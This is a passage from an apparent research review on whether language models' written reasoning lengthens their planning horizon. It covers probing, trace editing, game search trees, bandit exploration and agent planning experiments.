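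| Copy the whole state at one layer from another trace | 20.8% |

The comparison with the text edits is uneven because transplanting a trace changes the hidden states of all its tokens at every layer, whereas the hidden-state edits changed only a few tokens and left the earlier text for the model to reread. Similarly, when Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal and copied hidden states from the changed grid, copying a single layer never altered the move in 456 attempts, but copying all layers at once did. These results are consistent with a model that takes its decision from the text, but they do not prove that the hidden states are unimportant. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that changing GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states before it reasons, along the direction that predicts its answer, reversed almost no answers.

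These results concern only the next move. None of the experiments tested whether the text contains the fifth or tenth move, or whether changing a later part of a written route would change the first step.

The information may also remain in hidden states, but at tokens other than the ones the researchers chose. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the final answer at near chance, while a probe that could combine hidden states from across the trace succeeded on the same data. On arithmetic problems, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the hidden states of individual reasoning tokens into a run that answered directly. Hidden states from earlier tokens led the model to the correct solution more readily than those from later tokens.

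There is a hint of this in the grid world too. Okcu and colleagues asked the model in 15 situations whether each neighbouring square was blocked, and it answered correctly every time. Probes on the hidden states just before the action scored between 73% and 93%, depending on the direction. The model may have worked out its answers only when asked, but the probes still don't capture everything it can find out from the same grid.

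The findings after reasoning are poor evidence that deliberation shortens the agent's horizon. The last tokens mainly contain the next move, and the model relies heavily on the text it wrote to choose that move, but it is not known whether a longer plan exists elsewhere.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could first ask the model to write its next ten moves without further reasoning, once at the end of its trace and once when it has not reasoned at all. They could score each route by whether it leads to the goal, rather than by comparing it with the moves the agent later chose. If the reasoning produced a longer plan, the later moves in the route should improve along with the first.

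Researchers could test whether the plan is in the written text or in the model's hidden states. They could block the model's attention to the sentences that spell out the route while leaving all other hidden states unchanged. They could also train a probe on the whole trace and compare it with a second model that reads only the text. Both tests would need a baseline that uses only the grid, since the grid is enough to work out a good route.

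| Test | If the plan has narrowed | If the plan is in the text | If the plan is in other hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for ten moves after reasoning | Later moves no better than without reasoning | Later moves better | Later moves better |
| Block attention to the written route | Little change | Later moves much worse | Little change |
| Predict later moves from the text alone | No better than from the grid | Better than from the grid | No better than from the grid |
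| Predict later moves from hidden states across the trace | No better than from the grid | About as good as from the text | Better than from the text |

Studying an agent that keeps its plan from one action to the next would require further controls. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed the same household tasks with and without a plan the agent had written earlier, and compared the hidden states before each action. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. The drop could reflect rapid forgetting, but it could also occur because the replayed thoughts repeat parts of the plan, which would bring it back into the version meant to lack it. In an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the difference grew over time instead. Mehta and Datta therefore recommend making the same edits to the reasoning in both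 versions.

Knowing exactly where a model stores its plan would not show whether the plan determines its choice. Researchers could test this with pairs of grids that are identical except for one distant wall, which blocks the left corridor in one grid and the right corridor in the other. The correct first move would depend on a square three, six or twelve moves away. The greatest distance at which the model still chooses correctly in both grids would directly measure its lookahead depth. If that distance is three moves without reasoning and twelve with it, the reasoning has extended the agent's horizon, even if a probe on the last token finds only the next move, "left".

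## Search written out in reasoning traces and whether the move depends on it

When a language model plays a board game, it often writes out the moves it is considering and the replies it expects. Researchers can read this lookahead from the text, without a probe, and test whether the model's move depends on it. In the most detailed study so far, models sometimes wrote out lines several plies long, but their moves depended almost entirely on what they had written about the first ply.

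### Turning a trace into a search tree

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably rarer in training data than chess or Go, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

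Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games, with each pair meeting four times. Two settings of the same model counted as two models. Complete reasoning traces, 9,696 in all, were available for only 14 of the models, because the companies behind most proprietary models return only summaries.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. A move the player considered making became a node at depth 1, an expected reply a node at depth 2, the player's answer to that reply a node at depth 3, and so on. GPT-5 had to leave out any move that the trace didn't mention explicitly. As a check, a person converted 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree for 75% of them and the same maximum depth for 98.6%. It missed more nodes at greater depths, but it added false ones at about the same rate, so the trees were not systematically too shallow.

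### How far ahead the models wrote

The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies across the 14 models and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 between models. The 140 hand-transcribed trees contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no written reply.

People seem to look further ahead in this game. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated a planning depth of 4 to 6 plies. They inferred this from players' moves, using a program that searches the most promising lines first, drops weak branches and sometimes overlooks features of the board. They adjusted its parameters to predict each player's moves as well as possible, and took the length of the best line in its search tree as the player's planning depth. This depth increased as 30 people practised over five sessions. The 30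 people also gained 90 Elo points (a measure of playing strength), of which van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

The gap between 1.78 and 4 to 6 is hard to interpret because 1.78 comes from text and 4 to 6 comes from a fitted program. Players report looking less far ahead than the program estimates, and their reports are more comparable to a reasoning trace. Van Opheusden and colleagues also note that the later moves in the estimate are only loosely planned, and that the estimate falls if the program stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. A language model may also look ahead without writing anything down, as the chess network Leela does.

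Across the 14 models, those that wrote larger trees won more games. Chen and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of breadth, the number of candidate first moves, from that of depth. Breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not once breadth was included (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that depth has no effect, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth were correlated.

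The comparison between two settings of GPT-OSS-120B is cleaner because both use the same network. The model wrote larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium effort, so deliberation did improve its play. But the setting changes the whole trace, so the improvement could come from considering more candidate moves, reading the board more carefully or something else.

### Which parts of the tree predict the move

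To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for predicting the chosen move. Every rule scores a board position s with the same kind of heuristic, h(s). The heuristic takes a weighted count of the player's features, such as pairs and lines of three that the player could still extend to four, and subtracts the opponent's. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each language model.

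The rules differ in how they use the rest of the tree. The discount rule gives each position the value

V(s) = h(s) if the trace goes no further,

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max V(s′) if it is the model's turn,

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min V(s′) if it is the opponent's turn,

where s′ runs over the positions that the trace reaches from s in one ply. The minimum appears because the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the model. Setting γ to 1 gives the full-tree rule, in which only the ends of the written lines count. Setting it to 0 gives the myopic rule, which scores each position right after the model's own move and ignores everything below it. Here γ measures how much the deeper nodes influence the choice. It is not a time preference, since a win is worth the same whenever it comes.

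Suppose the trace contains two candidate moves, X and Y. The position after X scores 3, and the model has written two replies to it, which lead to scores of 2 and −4. The position after Y scores 1, and its only written reply leads to a score of 0. The value of X is 3(1 − γ) − 4γ = 3 − 7γ, and the value of Y is 1 − γ.

| Rule | Value of X | Value of Y | Favoured move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 1 | X |
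| Discount with γ = 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | X |
| Discount with γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Y |
| Full tree (γ = 1) | −4 | 0 | Y |

The switch from X to Y happens at γ = 1/3. Each rule assigns every move a probability proportional to e raised to the move's value. X therefore has a probability of 88% under the myopic rule and about 2% under the full-tree rule. Fitting γ means finding the γ that makes the moves a model played as likely as possible.

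Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to 13 models, leaving out one that had too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a program with tree search predicted people's moves better than one without it.

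A fourth rule ignored the tree and applied the heuristic to every legal move. It did worse than the rules that used the tree, so knowing which candidates a model wrote down helps. Knowing the candidates helped most for models that considered few of them, whose decisions depend heavily on which moves they think of.

The result mostly held up when Chen and colleagues replaced the heuristic with one that counts each player's pieces in every possible line of four. With this heuristic, γ was exactly zero for 10 of the 13 models, but 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A γ of 0.44 would change the choice in the example above. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B had a γ of only 0.21, so its better play did not come from giving more weight to the deeper parts of its tree.

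They also generated artificial moves from each rule and checked whether the fitting method could identify the rule that had produced them, which it could for 12 of the 13 models. However, the full-tree rule may be at a disadvantage on real traces. Because most candidates have no written reply, it often compares a position in which the model has just moved with one in which the opponent has had an extra turn. The fitted weights can only partly correct for this.

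"Myopic" here means only that a model doesn't use the consequences it has written out; it can still react to threats already visible on the board. If the opponent has an open line of three after the model's move, the opponent can win on the next ply. The heuristic counts such lines, so a model that avoids these positions acts as if it had looked two plies ahead, even under the myopic rule. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, and this weight was the only fitted parameter that predicted the win rate.

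### Deleting parts of the trace

A rule that predicts a model's moves may not describe how the model chooses them. So Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces and had each model choose again without further reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 had first labelled every paragraph of the traces by its role, the candidate it belonged to and the depth of the moves it mentioned. Each cell in the table lists the three models' results in the same order.

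| Text left out of the trace | Moves that changed | Same edit to the largest rejected branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the concluding paragraphs | 0.0% to 2.1% | (none) |
| Conclusion and the whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but with paragraphs restored that mention only first-ply moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

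Deleting the conclusion made almost no difference, which fits the grid world finding that a model has usually settled on its move before it writes a conclusion. Deleting the branch for the chosen move had a large effect, so the written reasoning does influence the choice. But between 40% and 68% of moves stayed the same even after that deletion, perhaps because the opening paragraphs, where the models read the board and looked for threats, were still there. In many positions, those paragraphs may have been enough to choose the move.

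The important comparison is between the last two rows, where restoring the deeper paragraphs after the shallow ones changed the rate by at most 2.1 percentage points. These deeper paragraphs mentioned only the opponent's replies. Even with paragraphs about longer lines and paragraphs that mixed several depths left out of the trace, the models made the same move at least 95% of the time.

This is good evidence that a model does not need to reread its deeper lines to repeat its choice, but weaker evidence that those lines never influenced the choice. A paragraph that ends a branch by calling the move strong may mention only that move, so it would count as shallow even if the judgement came from replies examined earlier. Restoring that paragraph would give the model the result of the deeper search without the lines that produced it.

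Many of the deeper lines may also have confirmed a move that already looked best, in which case deleting them should change little. A better test would use turns in which the model first chose one move, wrote down a reply that refuted it, and switched to another. The experimenter could rewrite the reply so that it is harmless, correct any later judgement that depends on it, and see whether the model goes back to its first choice.

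Finding such turns requires knowing the order in which a model visited its candidate moves. Chen and colleagues' trees lose some of that order because they merge repeated visits to a move. *ReJump* (2025) describes a format that preserves it by storing a trace as a tree of intermediate steps plus the sequence of jumps between them, including jumps back to check an earlier step or try an alternative. On the paper's two tasks, models with similar accuracy sometimes moved through their trees quite differently.

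### Why models might not use their deeper lines

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. The models may be unable to back up values, which requires finding the end of each line in thousands of tokens of prose, comparing the replies and carrying the result back to the right candidate. They may also have learned a different method, such as reacting to the most obvious threats. Or they may be right to keep to a short horizon, because the positions they imagine several plies ahead are often wrong.

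They also suggest why the unused text persists. Thinking takes effort for people, so they have reason to stop when it no longer affects the decision. Language models face little such pressure. Training that rewards only the final result may leave useless lookahead in place, and Chen and colleagues propose rewarding models for using what they find.

The study covers one game, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether its results apply to other kinds of tasks. Players can also do well at four-in-a-row by recognizing visible patterns, so deep search may be less useful there than in a puzzle where the first move makes sense only because of the fifth. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trace analysis had to leave out most of the proprietary models.

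Go problems offer a partial check because they require more reading ahead. The player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones against the opponent's best replies. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) also turned reasoning traces into trees. The table shows their results on the easiest problems when the models had to find the first move without a list of options. The depths probably include the judgement that ends each line, so a depth of 5 would be about four plies.

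| Model | Average maximum depth | Correct first moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (summaries only) | 3.9 | 65.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.8 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (summaries only) | 4.1 | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.1 | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.5 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.7 | 10.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 2.5 | 2.4% |

The model with the shallowest trees did worst, but otherwise depth did not predict success well. Depth also hardly changed with difficulty. Kimi-K2.5's average depth was 4.8, 5.3 and 4.9 on the three levels, although the harder problems have longer solutions. Bai and colleagues conclude that the size and shape of the tree matter less than whether the model finds the right candidate early and keeps working on it. Their score for this closely tracks accuracy, but this is partly built into the score, since a model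 that chooses the right move has usually written more about it.

They did not test whether the deeper lines affected the choice of move. In the failed traces, they found that models lost track of the board and did not check the opponent's best replies. This supports the explanation that deeper positions in a trace are often unreliable.

### Models trained to write out a search

The models in these studies learned to reason in free prose. Other researchers have trained models on written records of a search algorithm running, and those models' answers depend much more clearly on the later steps.

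In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained one on ideal solutions and the other on searches by simple algorithms, including the dead ends. Only about 57% of those searches found a solution, but the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained only on ideal solutions.

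With four numbers, a solution takes three operations, so both models had to look equally far ahead. The advantage came from being able to try a first operation and go back if it led nowhere. *Beyond A\** (2024) reports a similar benefit in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A transformer first learned to reproduce the steps of a classical search algorithm, and further training shortened its searches. It found an optimal solution to 93.7% of new puzzles with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original algorithm, and clearly outperformed models that wrote the plan directly.

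Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, came closest to the procedure that Chen and colleagues looked for. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on game data and then on search trees written as text, with position values from the chess program Stockfish. The prompt sets the depth and breadth of the search. The model scores its legal moves, writes out the continuations of the best ones, passes the values back up the tree by the minimax rule and outputs its move. Its tree had the requested depth and breadth in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

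In one example from Schultz and colleagues, the model's initial scores favoured a move to d6. After following its top three moves one ply further in its written search, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The model's chess rating also rose with the size of the search, up to a breadth of four and a depth of two plies beyond its own move. But they report this increase against the number of tokens, and larger searches can be broader as well as deeper, so the result does not show how much depth alone contributed.

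Even a model trained this way can find a plan and then fail to use it. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to search in text and then write down the plan it had found, using Sokoban, grid navigation and a block-stacking task. In the first format, each line gave an action and the resulting state, but when the model returned to an earlier state, the text did not show which one. The second format added a parent pointer, a number identifying the state that each action started from. Both versions learned from the same searches, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans and short searches.

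| Task | Solved without pointers | Solved with pointers | Search steps without pointers | Search steps with pointers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks | 97.3% | 100.0% | 8.25 | 7.31 |
| Navigation | 94.9% | 100.0% | 14.80 | 14.28 |
| Sokoban | 85.9% | 89.6% | 63.54 | 52.82 |

In 71% of the Sokoban puzzles that the model failed without parent pointers, its search had reached the goal but its final plan was wrong. These failures made up about one in ten of all the puzzles, and adding parent pointers reduced them to about one in twenty. In most runs, therefore, the model based its answer on the whole path it had found, and its first move belonged to a route it had already followed to the goal. Chen and colleagues did not find this kind of dependence in four-in-a-row.

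These models have advantages over a general reasoning model because they work on one narrow set of tasks with fixed rules, and their training examples always connect the final answer to the search. Kang and colleagues studied only one small model, so the benefit of pointers may not carry over to larger ones. Still, their result somewhat supports the idea that models fail to use deeper lines because they lose track of the tree. Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row experiment could test this directly if it were repeated with the same models labelling each imagined position with the one it came from. If the fitted γ rose, the format of the trace would be part of the problem. If it stayed near zero, the models would more likely be using a different method or giving little weight to their own predictions.

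## Experiments that switch written reasoning on or off in long tasks

In four-in-a-row, GPT-OSS-120B won more games at high reasoning effort but gave no more weight to the later moves it had written out. Written reasoning can therefore improve an agent's results without extending its lookahead, for example by preventing mistakes in steps the agent already knows how to do. Experiments that vary only the reasoning on a fixed task can measure such gains, but they usually record only whether the agent succeeded, which often makes the gains harder to explain.

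### Carrying out a plan that is already known

The running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues gives the model the plan. Looking ahead would not help, because the next word to look up does not affect how to handle the current one.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got almost every first sum right. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

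Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up within a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six, although the largest had about a trillion parameters. Models that reasoned first did far better:

| Model | Steps in a single turn | Errors per step, if all steps are equally reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
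| Best without written reasoning | 6 or fewer | 1 in 27 or worse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The last column is calculated from the formula H = ln(s)/ln(p) with s = 0.8. When the accuracy p is close to 100%, H is approximately ln(1/s)/(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the run. GPT-5's 2,176 steps measure execution length and imply a very low error rate, but they don't measure how many moves ahead GPT-5 would look in a game.

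In theory, a model could add up a list in a single forward pass, because addition has a parallel shortcut. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, which probably have no such shortcut. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models multiplied many more when they used it.

They also checked whether the gain came just from producing more tokens. They had Gemma3 12B, an open model from Google, answer the running-sum question many times without reasoning and took the most common result. Together, these answers used as many tokens as one reasoned answer, but this helped only slightly. The model seems to need to build on what it has already written, which it cannot do across separate short answers.

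Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, follows ten chained lookups without an error. But small differences in reliability still matter in long tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), agents worked through command-line tasks with several segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, so over six segments Claude succeeded in 47% of runs and GLM in 16%.

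### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-sum test, accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text could explain this, or the models' earlier mistakes could be causing new ones.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors.

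Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to produce a correct answer rather than a likely continuation of the text. Another is that the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation after each turn. Their reasoning traces also do not refer to earlier answers.

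If the second explanation is right, part of the benefit comes from forgetting rather than deliberation. Models without written reasoning also lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns. Showing only recent turns suits a running sum, which requires only the latest total, but many agents need information from much earlier in the run.

Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still made more errors after seeing errors. This result is less certain, because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning to go with the false answers. Telling models to recheck earlier sums helped Gemma3 only until the checks filled its context, and the Qwen3 models often made new mistakes while checking.

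Ordinary agents may have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rephrasing a shopping query and paging through irrelevant results.

A long run can also fail because the agent did not record something it would need later. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), agents carry out simulated scientific investigations with several stages. At very high reasoning effort, a strong model solved most of the short investigations but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while a reference solver solved 13. GPT-6.1 Sol then attempted investigations with 12 to 20 stages and failed 32 times. In 29 of these failures it never filled its notebook, and in the other three it did so only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its context.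 More notes might not have prevented every failure, but recording a reading for a later stage takes foresight, so this kind of failure is closer to myopia than an arithmetic error is.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the replies to it

Separating execution from planning helps settle part of an argument from 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The others involved swapping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks. The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly.

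On the easiest puzzles, models without thinking did as well as or better than models with it, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without it. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. They were especially surprised that giving a model the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not improve its results.

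Sinha and colleagues consider this a failure of execution, because a model that has the algorithm has nothing left to plan. An eight-disk puzzle requires 255 moves. If a model gets 99% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake, it will finish the puzzle only 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish 77% of the time. A model's success rate can therefore drop sharply on longer puzzles even if it understands them perfectly.

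*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, according to its human co-author, raised other objections. Some puzzles had no solution, and some answers exceeded the models' output limits. The number of moves is also a poor measure of how hard a solution is to find.

These replies don't explain every failure. The river puzzle with three pairs of travellers can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking went wrong after about four. It was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. An output limit or an accumulation of small slips is unlikely to have caused such an early failure. Claude probably had trouble finding the plan, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of the larger river puzzles in training. The models are now well out of date, so we can infer little about current agents from the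 difficulty at which these ones collapsed.

### Reasoning about unfamiliar chess positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested the effect of familiarity more directly. They gave GPT-5 three sets of 500 positions: well-known openings, positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and boards with pieces on random squares. They then compared minimal with moderate reasoning effort.

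Their score, centipawn loss, measures how much a move worsens the player's position according to the chess program Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. It is capped at 1,000, which is also the score for an illegal move.

| Type of position | Reduction in average loss from more reasoning | Tokens at moderate effort | Reduction per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known openings | 77% | 3,426 | 22.5% |
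| After random moves | 85% | 11,800 | 7.2% |
| Pieces on random squares | 65% | 16,953 | 3.8% |

The last column is poor evidence for Pleiss and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised, because its values would fall even if reasoning worked perfectly. No reduction can exceed 100%, so at 16,953 tokens even flawless play would have produced a reduction of only 5.9% per thousand tokens. The total reductions are more informative, and they were large for all three types of position.

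Much of the improvement on random boards came from making fewer illegal moves, and better lookahead is probably not the main reason for it. At minimal effort, GPT-5 proposed an illegal move in at least 70% of these positions, and its average loss was about 850. At moderate effort, its average loss was 299, so at most 30% of its moves could have been illegal. That is still a loss of about three pawns per move, so GPT-5 remained a weak player on these boards.

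### Calculating the best choice and then making another

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown average. Pressing an untried button may give less reward now, but what the agent learns can improve all its later choices. An agent that ignores this benefit behaves myopically, even if it can add up its past rewards correctly.

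In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) let three Gemma2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) choose among ten buttons for 50 presses. All three tried only about a quarter of the buttons without written reasoning. When they reasoned in writing, the smallest tried 40% and the other two 65%. Reasoning made the agents less greedy, but they still settled on one button too early, usually within the first ten presses.

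In a further test, the researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to use a standard method, the upper confidence bound. The method gives each button the value

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The agent then presses the button with the highest value. The second term favours buttons that the agent has rarely pressed, and it is infinite for untried ones, so the agent should try every button at least once.

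The model identified the button with the highest value in 87% of its reasoning traces. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the greedy choice, pressing the best button it had already tried. In one trace, it correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite value but then pressed the green one again, explaining that green's value was high enough to justify another try.

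This failure has little to do with lookahead, since the formula already included the value of exploring and the model only had to pick the largest number. It resembles the four-in-a-row result, in which models wrote out later moves that hardly affected their choice. But Gemma2 dates from 2024, and stronger models may follow their own calculations more reliably.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote a short piece of reasoning before each press, and the training strengthened reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the smaller model tried also rose by 12 percentage points, after falling early in training. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised this share further, from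 about 50% to 70%.

When the smaller model went through this training without written reasoning, it barely reached the level of the untrained model with reasoning. Doubling the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens made the smaller model about as good as the trained 9-billion-parameter model. But models trained to imitate the upper-confidence-bound method matched it whether or not their examples contained reasoning. The model apparently needs written reasoning to discover a better strategy from rewards, but needs it much less to follow one learned by imitation.

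The 87% and 58% come from the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, so these results do not establish that reinforcement learning closed the gap between calculation and choice. That model performed almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound method when the researchers made it try every button first. It could use information about the buttons well, but it did not collect enough on its own.

### Predicting a result instead of checking it

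Agents that work on software can often find out what an action does by trying it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when they reason about the result instead, using about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether it had succeeded. Signs of overthinking were planning at length without acting, issuing several actions that depended on one another without waiting for feedback, and stopping because the agent had predicted the outcome.

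Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher scores fixed fewer issues. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others. This is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure, because limited capability could lead a model both to score higher and to fix fewer issues. Smaller models did tend to have higher scores.

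A comparison within a single model points the other way. OpenAI's o1 fixed more issues at high reasoning effort (29.1%) than at low effort (21.0%), and its overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.4 compared with 2.8). "Overthinking" is therefore a misleading name for the score, which measures how much a model prefers predictions to feedback, not how much it reasons.

How the agent issued its actions had a larger effect. When o1 could call tools through a built-in interface instead of describing its actions in text, it fixed 47.7% of issues at high effort and its overthinking score fell to 1.1. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% of issues for $800, compared with $1,400 for the high-effort runs.

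The study tested models from early 2025 or before, so its scores do not show how common this behaviour is in current agents. Even then, the behaviour was not universal, since DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3. Later models can also make nearly the opposite mistake, repeating an action after the environment has shown that it doesn't work.

### Planning every step first or one at a time

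*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports many such repetitions in an experiment that varied how much an agent plans before acting. The agents answered questions by calling tools that search a database or Wikipedia. For example, to find out whether Instagram's parent company has more employees than Google, an agent has to identify the parent company, look up both numbers and compare them. One agent wrote the complete list of calls before making any, and revised it only if a call failed. The other chose one call at a time, reading each result before choosing the next. Both used the same tools, examples and language models.

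Across four models and five sets of questions, neither method was clearly more accurate, but the step-by-step agent read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens. The table includes the largest accuracy differences in each direction.

| Model and question set | Correct, whole plan first | Correct, one call at a time | Runs with a repeated call, whole plan first | Runs with a repeated call, one call at a time |
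| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.3% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% | 1.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

A repeated call uses the same tool with exactly the same input. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure encourages the agent to reconsider its strategy, while an agent that chooses only the next call may make the same call again. Repetition can't explain all the differences in accuracy, because GPT-5-mini repeated calls far more often on HotpotQA when it worked step by step, but its accuracy hardly changed.

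If planning everything first extended the agent's horizon, the advantage of planning should grow with the number of calls that depend on one another. Otani and colleagues tested this with a regression and found that longer chains of dependent calls reduced both agents' accuracy, by a similar amount in most settings.

Differences between the experiments may explain why FLARE succeeded even though it replans after every action. The weaker methods in the FLARE experiment chose moves by their immediate score, whereas Otani and colleagues' step-by-step agent could consider the whole question when choosing each tool call. Their tools were also predictable and, in the main tests, tolerated imprecise inputs, so a plan written in advance seldom became useless. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to work better when an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment.

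### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

Written reasoning helps most when the agent already has the information it needs and the hard part is using it correctly, as in keeping a running sum or following the rules of chess. On easy puzzles it mainly uses more tokens, and on routine database questions the amount of planning before each call has little effect on accuracy. Reasoning is most likely to do harm when the agent relies on a prediction about something it could learn by acting. The evidence for that harm is mostly correlational, and o1 did better with more reasoning even on software tasks.

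Bandit problems, in which the agent must try buttons to learn about them, fall in between. Written reasoning made the Gemma2 models explore more, but still too little, even when they had calculated that they should explore.

Apart from Otani and colleagues' regression, these results provide little evidence on whether reasoning helps more when a consequence is further away. Longer tasks also offer more chances to make a mistake, so a reasoning agent may do better on them only because it executes each step more reliably. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting the agent make only the first choice, having a program carry out the later steps, and moving the payoff from the second step to the tenth. If reasoning then helped more when the payoff came later, it would be hard to attribute the increase to better execution.

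## Choices between sooner and later rewards, and between own and shared gain

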